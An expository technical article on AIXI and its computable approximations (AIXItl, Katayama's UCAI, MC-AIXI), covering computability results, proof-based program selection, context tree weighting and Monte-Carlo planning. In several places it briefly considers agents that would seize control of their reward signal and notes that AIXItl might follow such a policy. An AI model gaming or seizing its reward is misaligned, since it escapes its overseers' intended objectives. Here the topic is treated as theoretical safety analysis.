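# Which safety results about AIXI hold for its computable approximations

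## AIXI, and what it means for a result about it to survive

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that collects as much reward as possible in a world it does not know. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining sequential decision theory, which gives the best action when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives a way to predict when they are not. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) suggests AIXI as a mathematical definition of the problem of artificial intelligence when computing power is unlimited. No computer can run AIXI, but AI safety researchers study it because its definition is exact enough to prove things about. Their results concern agents seizing control of their reward signal, self-modification, death, the influence of starting beliefs, and guarantees for more cautious variants.

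Computable approximations of AIXI use parts of its definition. Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs up to length l and running time t, and MC-AIXI uses a learned model and a sampled search. What a result about AIXI implies for either approximation depends on whether the approximation keeps the part of AIXI that produces the result.

### Agent, environment and value

At each time step t, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy maps each history to the next action, and an environment maps each history and action to probabilities for the next percept. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike 2016), a doctoral thesis that contains much of the modern theory, gives the example of a robot. The robot's actions move motors and send data packets, its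 observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

Most work on reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) assumes that the latest observation holds everything relevant to the next choice. In AIXI's setting, any detail of the history may matter, no situation ever recurs exactly, and the environment may contain traps that the agent can never escape. The remaining assumptions are fairly mild. There are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some program could compute the environment.

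Two easily overlooked features of the set-up will matter a good deal. First, the reward is a number inside the percept, and Leike deliberately leaves aside where that number comes from. Second, the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. This is accurate for a chess program but less so for a robot, whose computer is physically part of its environment.

An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so the agent weights the reward at step k by a discount γ<sub>k</sub>, chosen so that all the discounts together have a finite total. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h of t − 1 steps, is then

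$$V_\nu^\pi(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\;\Big|\;h\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k .$$

The value is the discounted reward that the policy can expect from here on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A simpler alternative is to add up undiscounted rewards as far as a planning horizon m and ignore the rest. In practice, discounting also limits how far ahead the agent needs to plan. If each step has 99% of the weight of the one before, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the remaining weight, so planning no further than that reduces the value by at most 0.01. But too short a horizon can make an agent perform badly. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games in which the only reward comes at the end of a won game. An agent that maximises just the next reward plays very badly.

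### The action rule

With a planning horizon m, AIXI's choice at step t is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h,\,a_{t:m}).$$

The symbol ξ at the far right stands for AIXI's beliefs. If the agent knew the true environment, that environment's probabilities would stand there, and the formula would be ordinary planning. AIXI does not know it, so it uses a weighted average over every environment that a program can compute:

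$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})\ \text{begins with}\ e_{1:t}}2^{-|p|}.$$

Here U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and p is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. The probability of a sequence of percepts is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it in response to those actions. A program of length |p| bits has weight 2<sup>−|p|</sup>, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. This weighting toward short programs is the universal prior. An equivalent form averages over environments ν with weights 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup>, where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Both forms depend on U, since an environment with a short program on one machine may need a long one on another.

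AIXI learns by conditioning ξ on the history, so it needs no separate learning mechanism. A program that has printed a wrong percept drops out of the sum, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. An environment that involves chance loses weight when it gave a low probability to what happened, but its weight need not fall to zero. This is Bayes' rule. Leike uses it to show that the value of a policy under ξ is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by each environment's current (posterior) probability, which is useful for calculation.

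The row of maxima and sums describes the agent's planning and is easiest to read from right to left. At the last step, for each possible history, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it averages over the percepts that could lead to those last choices and again takes the best action. It repeats this back to the present, maximizing over each action and averaging over each percept. Because the maxima and sums alternate, each future choice can depend on the percepts that will have arrived by then. This also means that planning takes a lot of computation, even without the work of computing ξ. With only two actions and two percepts, a 20-step plan has about a trillion branches.

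### Two levers

In a simple example, an agent is in one of two environments and has m pulls to divide between two levers, with undiscounted rewards. The steady lever gives a reward of ½ on every pull in both environments. The doubtful lever always gives 0 in the first environment and always gives 1 in the second. The shortest program for the second environment is two bits longer than the shortest program for the first, so the second environment has a quarter of the first's weight. The first therefore has probability 4/5 and the second 1/5.

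With five pulls, the agent can try the doubtful lever first. With probability 1/5 the lever pays 1, so the agent knows it is in the second environment and collects 1 four more times, for a total of 5. With probability 4/5 the lever pays nothing, and the agent switches to the steady lever, for a total of 2. The average is 1/5 × 5 + 4/5 × 2 = 2.6. Starting with the steady lever yields at most 2.5 on average, so AIXI tries the doubtful one first.

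| Pulls left | Steady lever first | Doubtful lever first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Exploration comes out of the arithmetic here without any separate drive to explore. It also has a price: an agent that knew its environment from the start would expect 3.0 from five pulls. And exploration may never happen. The steady lever pays the same in both environments, so pulling it teaches the agent nothing and the probabilities stay at 4/5 and 1/5. If the program for the second environment is n bits longer than the other, the doubtful lever is worth a try only when more than 2<sup>n</sup> pulls remain. At two bits that means more than four pulls, and at twenty bits more than a million. A small change in what counts as a short program can therefore settle what the agent ever finds out. (The exact tie at four pulls is a nuisance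 of another kind, which comes up below.)

### Environments that may stop

Some programs print a few percepts and then fall silent, either because they halt or because they compute for ever without printing anything more. The probabilities they define have a gap. Write ν(x) for the probability that the percepts begin with the string x. For an ordinary probability measure, the probabilities of all the one-step continuations of x add up to ν(x). For a semimeasure they may add up to less:

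$$\nu(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{a}\nu(xa).$$

As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, such a ν describes a random output that may be finite or infinite, and ν(x) is the chance that the output begins with x. The missing probability is the chance that the output stops after x.

AIXI cannot leave such programs out of its mixture, because no algorithm can determine which programs go on forever. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains this and gives an example of how the gap changes a choice. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the environment stops before the reward arrives. The usual value function counts everything after a stop as zero, so with discounts ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth only ⅔.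 The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies or as the chance that a hypothesis has nothing more to predict. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death.

### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal computer defines the prior. Suppose that a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then an environment could run that program and give reward 0 for as long as the agent follows the policy, and reward 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture. As AIXI follows the policy, it learns to predict rewards of 0, and its estimate of its own future value eventually falls below w. But departing would be worth at least w, because AIXI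 would receive 1 at every later step in an environment of weight at least w. AIXI would therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

A weaker standard is limit computability. A function is limit computable if some program keeps giving answers, changes them only finitely many times and ends on the right one, with no signal that it has done so. For a number, the answers need only converge to the right value. Ties can make even this standard hard to meet. In the lever example with four pulls left, the two choices are worth exactly the same, but a program may have only running estimates of the probabilities. It can approach ξ from below, but a conditional probability is a quotient of two such quantities, so its estimates can go up as well as down. If the estimate for the second environment fluctuates around 1/5, the recommended lever may switch forever.

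It shouldn't matter which lever the agent pulls in that case, so an ε-optimal policy, whose value is within ε of the best, is enough. Leike and Hutter round the values to a grid of width ε/2 and fix a rule for ties, so that the choice eventually stops changing. The result is a limit-computable, ε-optimal version of AIXI with an infinite horizon.

How incomputable AIXI is depends on how its definition counts rewards in environments that may stop. Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition counted rewards only in histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter show that if one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives a tiny reward once and lets the environment continue, the original agent chooses the tiny reward. Their recursive definition counts every reward received. The table gives the upper bounds they prove. A halting oracle is an imaginary device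 that can determine, for any program, whether it ever stops.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent for one known, computable environment that never stops | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward received | limit computable given a halting oracle | limit computable |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end | limit computable given a still stronger oracle | limit computable given a halting oracle |

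Leike and Hutter state without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove something narrower. Their lower bound rules out limit computability only for the original definition with an infinite horizon, on a universal computer built for the purpose. For the recursive definition, they show only that AIXI can be at least as hard as the halting problem, and limit-computable functions can be that hard too. The upper and lower bounds do not meet, and AIXI's exact place between them is still open.

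Even finding an ε-optimal policy is undecidable for environments in general. Leike and Hutter build an environment that copies ξ until a certain signal appears. After the signal, one action gives a reward of ½ forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain search through the integers succeeds, and otherwise the environment stops. They give this environment a large weight in the mixture. Every policy within 1/9 of the optimum must then pick the second action exactly when the search succeeds, and so it solves a problem that no algorithm can solve in general.

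The first row of the table gives the encouraging result that a program can calculate an ε-optimal action by cutting off the planning tree at a finite depth, provided the environment is known, computable and certain to continue. We can infer from this theorem that an agent also has a computable ε-optimal policy if its mixture is computable and certain to continue. MC-AIXI uses a mixture of this kind, but it includes far fewer environments than AIXI's.

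### Why closeness in the limit is a weak promise

A limit-computable version of AIXI is an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any point to take its current answer. If it has run for long enough, the answer is close to correct, but, as Leike and Hutter remark, nobody knows how long that is. For the universal computers used in the undecidability proof, no program can calculate a sufficient running time in advance. If one could, running the algorithm for that long would compute the ε-optimal policy, which the proof shows is impossible. So the convergence theorem does not establish whether the agent's choice after a given amount of computation, such as a year on a given machine, resembles AIXI's.

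Even if the budget happens to be enough, an ε-optimal agent may behave quite differently from AIXI. It may take another action wherever the difference in value is below ε. With the 99% discount and ε a little above 0.01, it may ignore any advantage that begins more than 459 steps ahead. It can also act arbitrarily badly in an environment while that environment's posterior probability is below ε, because the environment then contributes less than ε to the average. An ε-optimal agent might therefore not seize its reward signal where AIXI would do so for a small or remote gain, but it might also fail to avoid a disaster that AIXI avoids despite thinking it unlikely.

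The limit of more computation is easy to confuse with a second limit, that of more experience. Even with unlimited computing power, several standard results for learning agents guarantee only that the agent acts well eventually, as the number of steps grows. Leike points out that such guarantees ignore any finite number of steps, so an agent can be arbitrarily lazy at first and still satisfy them.

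*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more hopeful about approximation. AIXI sets the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence. The score is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, weighted toward simple ones. Existing approximations suggest that it improves with more computation and data, given the right algorithms. That may well be true, but because the score is an average, it can rise while the agent's behavior in one environment moves further from AIXI's. Safety results tend to be about particular environments, such as one containing a device that lets the agent set its own reward.

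### Four verdicts

When a computable agent takes AIXI's place, a result about AIXI can fare in four ways.

- *Proved for the approximation.* A theorem covers the computable agent itself, with its own limits on time, horizon and the environments it considers.
- *Holds in the limit of more computation.* A theorem says that the agent's values or choices approach AIXI's as its resources grow. Without a rate of convergence, nothing follows for any particular budget.
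- *Seen in a running agent.* Someone ran the program and it behaved as the result predicts. This is evidence about that program, in the environments and with the settings of the test.
- *Fails or has no counterpart.* There is a counterexample, or the approximation lacks the step that produces the result in AIXI.

The verdict on a result can differ between AIXItl and MC-AIXI. Sometimes a result has two verdicts for the same agent, such as one based on a proof in the limit and another based on a small-scale experiment. For some pairs of result and agent there is neither a theorem nor an experiment, so the verdict is an inference from the definitions and carries less weight.

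## AIXItl: choosing among programs with provable claims

AIXItl is a computable agent with a limit l on the length of the programs it considers and a limit t on the time they may take per cycle, which is one action and the percept that follows. Hutter first considers a different agent, which keeps AIXI's action rule but restricts the mixture to environments that a program of at most l bits can compute in time t. He rejects it because it would still have to search the whole planning tree and would have an advantage only over other agents that search by brute force. At chess, it would outperform any brute-force player with time limit t, but such players are very poor.

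AIXItl applies the limits to policies instead. It runs short, fast programs that could serve as agents, and in each cycle it takes the action of the program rated highest for future reward. The programs can choose actions by any method, such as searching a planning tree or following a few rules of thumb.

Ideally, AIXItl would choose the program with the highest value under ξ, AIXI's mixture over all computable environments, but no algorithm can compute that value. Hutter therefore has each program output an estimate of its own value along with its action, and admits only programs that provably never overestimate it.

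### Valid approximations

In cycle k, a program p reads the history h and prints an action and a number w<sub>k</sub>(h), its claim. If any claim were allowed, a program that always printed the largest possible number would always win. Hutter calls p a valid approximation, written VA(p), if

$$w_k(h)\;\le\;V^{p}_{\xi}(h)\qquad\text{for every cycle }k\text{ and every history }h.$$

The right-hand side is the expected total reward under ξ, up to the planning horizon, if p chooses every action from now on. A program is invalid if it claims more than this in even one possible history, but it can claim far less and still be valid. For example, a program that always claims zero is valid when rewards are non-negative.

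The condition covers histories that p would never have produced, because another program may have chosen the earlier actions. If p can achieve little from such a history, it must claim a correspondingly low value there.

The value here also omits the usual division by the probability of the history. That probability is the same for every program, so omitting the division does not change the ranking. Omitting it also makes the best achievable value easier to approximate. The undivided value is a sum over environment programs, and with non-negative rewards it only grows as a computer finds more programs that match the history. A calculation that stops early may therefore give a number that is too low but never one that is too high, as a valid claim requires. Hutter argues from this that there are provably valid programs whose claims come as close as one likes to the best achievable value, given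 enough time.

### The algorithm

AIXItl has a third limit, l<sub>P</sub>, on the length of proofs. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Write out every string of l<sub>P</sub> bits and check whether it encodes a proof, in a chosen formal logic, that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs for which there is such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program fails to print a claim and an action within t steps in some cycle, stop it, set its claim for that cycle to zero and fill in an arbitrary action.
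4. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history and take the action of the one with the highest claim. Receive the next percept and repeat.

AIXItl finishes searching for proofs before it takes its first action. *Goedel Machines*, which proposes a rival design that looks for proofs that changing its own code would be useful, describes AIXItl's proof search as hard-wired brute force. The list of admitted programs never changes after the search, but AIXItl can still learn because these programs read the history and keep their working memory from one cycle to the next. Experience affects only what the programs do and which of them is in control.

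### Three programs and two levers

Suppose AIXItl has five pulls on the two levers from the previous section. The steady lever always gives a reward of ½, and the doubtful one has a 1/5 chance of being the kind that always gives 1. Suppose also that AIXItl has only three programs to consider, and that the second is valid but has such convoluted code that no proof of its validity fits within l<sub>P</sub> bits.

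| Program | Value under the mixture | Claim at the start | Valid? | Short enough proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull the steady lever | 2.5 | 2.5 | yes | yes |
| Try the doubtful lever once, then keep to the better lever | 2.6 | 2.6 | yes | no |
| Always pull the doubtful lever | 1.0 | 5.0 | no | no |

If AIXItl went by claims alone, it would follow the third program and collect 1.0 on average. The validity test removes that program, assuming that the formal logic proves nothing false. The test also removes the second program, which is the best of the three and whose choices AIXI would match. AIXItl therefore follows the first program and pulls the steady lever.

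This lowers expected reward by only 0.1, but it means that AIXItl never explores here, while AIXI does. With a larger l<sub>P</sub>, the search would find the missing proof and AIXItl would try the doubtful lever first.

### The optimality theorem and its price

Hutter's theorem covers every program p that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of validity no longer than l<sub>P</sub>. For any such p, AIXItl's claim, which is the claim of the program it selects, is at least as high as p's in every cycle and after every history. The proof is almost immediate, because AIXItl selects the program with the highest claim and p is one of the candidates.

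Hutter calls an agent that always claims at least as much as another "effectively more or equally intelligent". Because this order compares claims rather than rewards, a program that earns a lot but can justify only a small claim ranks below one that earns less but can prove a larger claim. The theorem also does not cover valid programs whose shortest proof is too long, such as the second program in the table. Hutter acknowledges both limits. He doubts that a sophisticated program could find good actions without some process of justifying them, but concedes that the justification may not translate into a bound on value within a reasonable time.

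The computation time per cycle is of the order of 2<sup>l</sup> × t. With l = 100, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> candidate programs. If they all had to run, a machine that ran a billion billion programs per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. Yet 100 bits is only about twelve characters of text, which is very little space for a good chess program.

The setup takes even more computation, of the order of l<sub>P</sub><sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>l<sub>P</sub></sup>. A proof about a program has to include the program, so l<sub>P</sub> is normally much larger than l. At l<sub>P</sub> = 1,000, which is still very short for a proof, there are about 10<sup>301</sup> strings to check. The code for AIXItl is tiny, since it consists of a constant part and the three limits.

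Nobody can run AIXItl at a useful size, so what we know about its behavior comes from theorems and from reasoning about its definition. Some of the claims below rest only on that reasoning.

### When control passes from one program to another

Suppose that AIXItl does find the proof for the second program in the lever example. This program's claim of 2.6 is the highest in the first cycle, so the agent pulls the doubtful lever. Suppose the reward is 1. The remaining four pulls are now worth 4, but the program has only t steps to justify a claim and may reach only 1.5, which is still valid because it does not exceed 4. The steady program claims 2.0 for the same four pulls, so it takes over, and the agent abandons a lever that would have given a reward of 1 every time.

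Averaged over both cases, AIXItl now collects 1/5 × 3 + 4/5 × 2 = 2.2, which is less than the winning program claimed and less than the 2.5 that the steady program would have earned alone. The winning claim was correct for a program that stays in control up to the horizon, but AIXItl may replace the program in the next cycle. By the definitions, then, AIXItl itself need not be a valid approximation. The theorem still holds because it only compares claims cycle by cycle.

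The timer creates a similar gap, because the proof of validity is about the original program, which has no timer. A program can claim a high value now based on actions it would take in a later cycle, but if it runs too slowly in that cycle, the timer will replace those actions with arbitrary ones.

Hutter raises the related problem that a program may steer the world into a situation only it can handle, so that no other program can profitably replace it. He compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, which is usually worse than changing players between games. He expects little trouble in environments that divide into separate episodes.

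AIXI evaluates the first step of a plan on the assumption that it will choose the later steps by the same rule. AIXItl may start a plan because one program claims a high value for it, then drop it when another program claims a higher one. This difference affects any safety argument in which AIXI carries out a plan over many steps, such as gaining control of a resource and using it later. Switching programs could interrupt a dangerous plan, but it could equally interrupt a precaution.

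The validity condition prevents any admitted program from claiming more for its own policy than ξ assigns to it, so apart from the two gaps above, AIXItl errs only by undervaluing policies. If ξ itself gives a high value to seizing the reward signal, though, a valid program can claim that value, and AIXItl will follow it if no other program claims more. With very tight limits, every admitted program may claim zero. The agent's actions then depend mostly on the tie-breaking rule, and little on the reward or ξ.

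### Worlds that are easy to describe and hard to compute

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so only a lack of information can limit it. Hutter illustrates this with RSA, a cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number. The public key contains enough information to work out the decryption rule, so AIXI needs very little experience to read encrypted messages. AIXItl would have to factor the key, and no practical setup time is long enough for that.

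Proofs can also save computation. Some environments have both a short, slow program and a longer, faster one. A proof that the two are equivalent lets a candidate program count the short one's large weight toward its claim without running the short one.

The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* argues that the need for proof can stop AIXItl from learning a trivial rule. In each round of a game, the agent sees a 512-bit string and presses either button 0, which pays nothing, or button 1, which pays a dollar. It then sees a 256-bit string whose hash is the 512-bit string. A hash is easy to compute from the original string but practically impossible to reverse. The strings don't affect the reward, and AIXI should soon learn to press 1 most of the time.

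AIXI's simplest explanation of the past rounds is that every long string is the hash of a short one. A program inside AIXItl can count this explanation toward its claim only if it establishes that the current string is also a hash, which it cannot do before it receives the short string. It must instead use explanations that treat the current round as an exception. But a round that is exceptional in one way may be exceptional in others, and might reward button 0. The past rounds provide no evidence about this, however many there have been. The choice of button then depends on which exception has the shorter program, and so on the programming language that defines ξ.

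A commenter objected that AIXItl should handle the problem, because how the two strings are related doesn't affect which button is rewarded. The reply was that AIXItl treats a string it cannot prove to be a hash just as it would treat one it knew was not a hash. Neither side offers a proof. The failure also requires a language in which "this round rewards button 0" is shorter than "this round gives rewards as usual", which would be strange. Still, the more general point seems right that AIXItl's claims can omit the explanation that dominates AIXI's beliefs, and that more experience does not necessarily correct this.

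### Whether AIXItl approaches AIXI

The claims refer to the same ξ that AIXI uses, so AIXItl inherits the faults of ξ. Leike concludes that AIXItl is also affected by a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI keeps to an arbitrary policy because it expects that deviating would end all future reward. Because ξ places the agent outside its environment, AIXItl is also unlikely to be better than AIXI at predicting its own destruction.

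The need for proofs adds another fault, which Leike demonstrates with what he calls the Gödel prior. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers), cannot prove its own consistency. Leike takes a program q that lists everything that follows from these axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. He then builds a universal computer that, in cycle k, first runs q for k steps. If q halts, the computer prints a claim of 2 for whatever program it is running. Otherwise it runs that program normally.

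Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts, and the new computer behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But if q did halt, every program would at some point claim a value of 2, which is too high because values never exceed 1. Any proof that some program is valid would therefore also prove that q never halts, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl's list of admitted programs is empty however large l, t and l<sub>P</sub> are, and the algorithm does not specify what to do then. The optimality theorem remains true only because there is no program for AIXItl to match. The construction works against any formal system that cannot prove its own consistency.

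Researchers have disagreed about whether AIXItl converges to AIXI as its three limits grow. Hutter expected its behavior to converge "in some sense". Leike states that it does not converge, and calls AIXItl needlessly complicated. Stopping the limit-computable version of AIXI after a set time also gives a computable agent, which does approach AIXI as that time increases. More recently, Wyeth and Hutter write that one can show convergence for AIXItl, depending on the strength of the proof system, and cite a theorem in a 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt. The argument relies on a computer being able to approach the value from below, which can fail if rewards may be negative.

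These statements are compatible because AIXItl approaches AIXI in the limit for some combinations of universal computer and proof system but not for others. The Gödel prior combines a proof system with a universal computer designed to defeat it. A stronger system that can prove Peano arithmetic consistent would not have the same trouble with that computer. Even when AIXItl does approach AIXI, no rate of convergence is known, and at any particular l, t and l<sub>P</sub> it may behave quite differently from AIXI, as it does with the levers.

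### Katayama's unlimited variants

Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, criticizes AIXItl's limits on program length and time. The length limit is the greater concern, because nobody knows in advance how long a program for the universe must be. But Katayama describes AIXItl as limiting the programs for its *environment*. That describes the agent with a smaller mixture, which Hutter dropped. In the proof-based AIXItl, the limits apply to policies, and ξ still includes every computable environment, so the criticism does not quite fit the algorithm described above.

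Katayama returns to AIXI's action rule, with its planning tree and its mixture of infinitely many environments, and removes the obstacles to computing it. One obstacle is that some environment programs run forever without producing their next output, so Katayama writes the environments in a language in which every program terminates, such as a typed lambda calculus (a formal language that checks what kind of data each function accepts). Such a language can simulate any Turing machine up to any given time limit.

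Another obstacle is that the sum over environments is infinite. Long programs have little total weight, so a computer that has examined all programs up to some length can compute the sum to within a small error. Examining longer programs gives more digits. Katayama uses a number system with the digits −1, 0 and 1, so that the computer never has to change a digit it has printed. In ordinary binary, a carry from far to the right could still change an earlier digit. When adding 0.01010… and 0.00101…, for example, the first digit may remain undecided forever.

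The first theorem is that a computer can calculate the value of every action to any precision, given a finite planning horizon and bounded, rational rewards. This is stronger than limit computability, because the computer never revises a digit after outputting it.

Exact ties remain a problem, because comparing two equal numbers with endless digits never finishes. Katayama deals with this by reducing the weight of each environment program by a tiny random fraction, at most one part in 2<sup>64</sup>. The two levers with four pulls left would then no longer be exactly equal in value. The second theorem is that the entire agent, including its choice of action, is now computable with probability 1. Katayama calls this agent UCAI, for Unlimited Computable AI.

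UCAI keeps more of AIXI than AIXItl does. It plans with a single mixture and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it doesn't have to choose among programs or prove their claims. We can infer that a result about AIXI that depends only on maximizing expected reward over a broad mixture should also hold for UCAI, if the result holds for a finite horizon and the mixture contains the environments it requires.

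Requiring every program to terminate means that the language cannot express every computable function that always gives an answer. If its programs are numbered, for example, no program in the language computes the function that runs program n on input n and adds one, because that function differs from each program n on input n. Katayama argues that this hardly matters in practice, because an environment only has to compute one step per cycle and can still simulate a Turing machine over many cycles by keeping the machine's tape as a physical object. This seems reasonable for most worlds that an agent might meet, but the restriction still means that UCAI's mixture is not universal in AIXI's sense.

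UCAI also needs an unpredictable amount of computation for each action. It saves work by using longer environment programs only when the shorter ones don't settle the choice, but it still has to simulate each environment many times per cycle. If there is a deadline, Katayama suggests choosing at random among the actions still tied on the digits calculated so far. Katayama expects UCAI to be more powerful than AIXItl even then, but the two theorems do not cover an agent with a deadline. If the deadline is short enough, all the actions may still be tied, and UCAI would choose among all of them at random.

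## MC-AIXI: a learned model and a sampled search

MC-AIXI is the approximation of AIXI that people can run in practice. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) built it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* by keeping AIXI's action rule and replacing the parts no computer can handle. A mixture of small statistical models replaces the mixture of all programs, and a search that samples possible futures replaces the full planning tree. The agent also plans only a few steps ahead instead of to the end of its life, and it makes up for this by taking random actions while it learns.

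### From all programs to suffix trees

MC-AIXI records its history as a string of bits and learns to predict the next bit from the bits just before it. The models in its mixture are prediction suffix trees. To use a tree, MC-AIXI starts at the root and reads the history backward from the most recent bit, taking one branch for a 1 and the other for a 0, until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds the probability that the next bit is 1. Veness and colleagues give an example with three leaves, for histories ending in 1, 00 and 10. The history 1110 leads to the leaf for 10, where the probability of a 1 is 0.3.

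The agent learns the numbers at the leaves by counting. If a zeros and b ones have followed a leaf's context so far, the agent estimates the chance of another 1 with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator:

$$\Pr(\text{next bit}=1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

At an unused leaf, the estimated probability of a one is ½. It falls to ¼ after a single zero, and to 1/22 after ten zeros and no ones. It never reaches 0, so the agent never rules out any percept.

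The right tree is also unknown, so the agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D. The weight of a tree is 2<sup>−Γ</sup>, where Γ is the number of bits needed to describe its shape. The description lists the nodes from the root, with a 1 for each node that branches and a 0 for each leaf. Leaves at depth D need no symbol because they can't branch. The description of the three-leaf tree is 10100 if D is 3 and 101 if D is 2. Bigger trees have longer descriptions and so less weight, and this is all that MC-AIXI keeps of AIXI's preference for short programs.

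With a maximum depth of two there are only five trees, few enough to average by hand. Suppose the history is 1001. The first two bits serve only as context. The third bit is 0, and every tree gives it a probability of ½ because all the leaves are unused. The fourth bit is 1, and its probability depends on the tree. In three of the trees, the third and fourth bits belong to the same leaf, where the earlier 0 has lowered the chance of a 1 to ¼. The other two have separate leaves for the contexts 10 and 00, so the fourth bit falls in an unused leaf, where the chance is still ½.

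| Bits that the tree uses | Description | Weight before the fourth bit | Chance of a 1 | Weight after seeing the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| The last bit | 100 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| The last bit and, if it is 1, the one before | 110 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| The last bit and, if it is 0, the one before | 101 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| The last two bits | 111 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/5 |

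The mixture's probability of a 1 is the weighted average of the trees' probabilities, 5/16. Bayes' rule then multiplies each tree's weight by the probability it assigned to the 1 and divides by 5/16.

Listing the trees soon becomes hopeless. There are 26 at depth three and more than 450,000 at depth five, and Veness and colleagues used depths between 32 and 96. Context tree weighting (CTW) finds the same average without a list. It keeps one full tree with counts at every node, and gives each node n above the maximum depth the probability

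$$P_w^{n}=\tfrac12\,P_{kt}^{n}+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}.$$

Here P<sub>kt</sub> is the estimator's probability for the bits recorded at the node, and n0 and n1 are the two nodes below it. The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers the trees that branch there. In the example, the root's value is ½ × 1/8 + ½ × 3/16 × 1 = 5/32. This matches the probability the table implies for the last two bits together, ½ × 5/16. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path, so the work per bit is proportional to D.

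Actions enter the history as context, but the agent does not predict them. It predicts percepts using a separate context tree for each bit. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier version that used a single tree and did about as well. The agent predicts reward bits the same way as observation bits, from patterns in the recent history.

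CTW is exact Bayesian averaging, so the only approximation in learning is the choice of models, which is drastically restricted. In Veness and colleagues' Pacman test, one action and percept take up 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers less than four full cycles. Anything older affects predictions only through the counts, so such an agent cannot represent the hypothesis that pressing a button a hundred steps ago permanently changed the reward, unless the change keeps showing up in recent percepts. CTW's probabilities always add up to one, so the mixture also contains no environments that may stop.

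### Sampling the future

For planning, MC-AIXI uses a search algorithm named ρUCT. It builds part of AIXI's planning tree from simulated futures, each m steps long. Every simulation has four phases:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the present history, the search picks actions with the formula below and draws percepts from the agent's model, until it reaches the edge of the tree built so far.
2. *Expansion.* It adds a new node there.
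3. *Rollout.* It continues with random actions and sampled percepts up to the horizon.
4. *Backup.* It adds up the reward of the whole simulation and updates the average at each node along the path.

At a history h, the selection phase picks the action a with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

The first term is the average reward of past simulations that took this action, scaled by the horizon and by the range of possible rewards, from α to β. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and T counts visits. The search picks untried actions before any others. The constant C sets the size of the bonus, so raising C makes the search tree shallower and wider. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward.

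During a simulation, the agent updates its context trees with the imagined percepts as if they were real, and reverses the updates afterwards. The search can therefore account for the value of gathering information, as AIXI does.

With a suitable C, the estimates converge to the exact values under the model as the number of simulations grows, and the chance of choosing a worse action goes to zero. Veness and colleagues derive this result from an earlier theorem about UCT, which ρUCT generalizes, by treating each history as a separate state. So, given its model, the agent's planning approaches AIXI's as computation increases, but the agent in their experiments learned with 500 simulations per decision.

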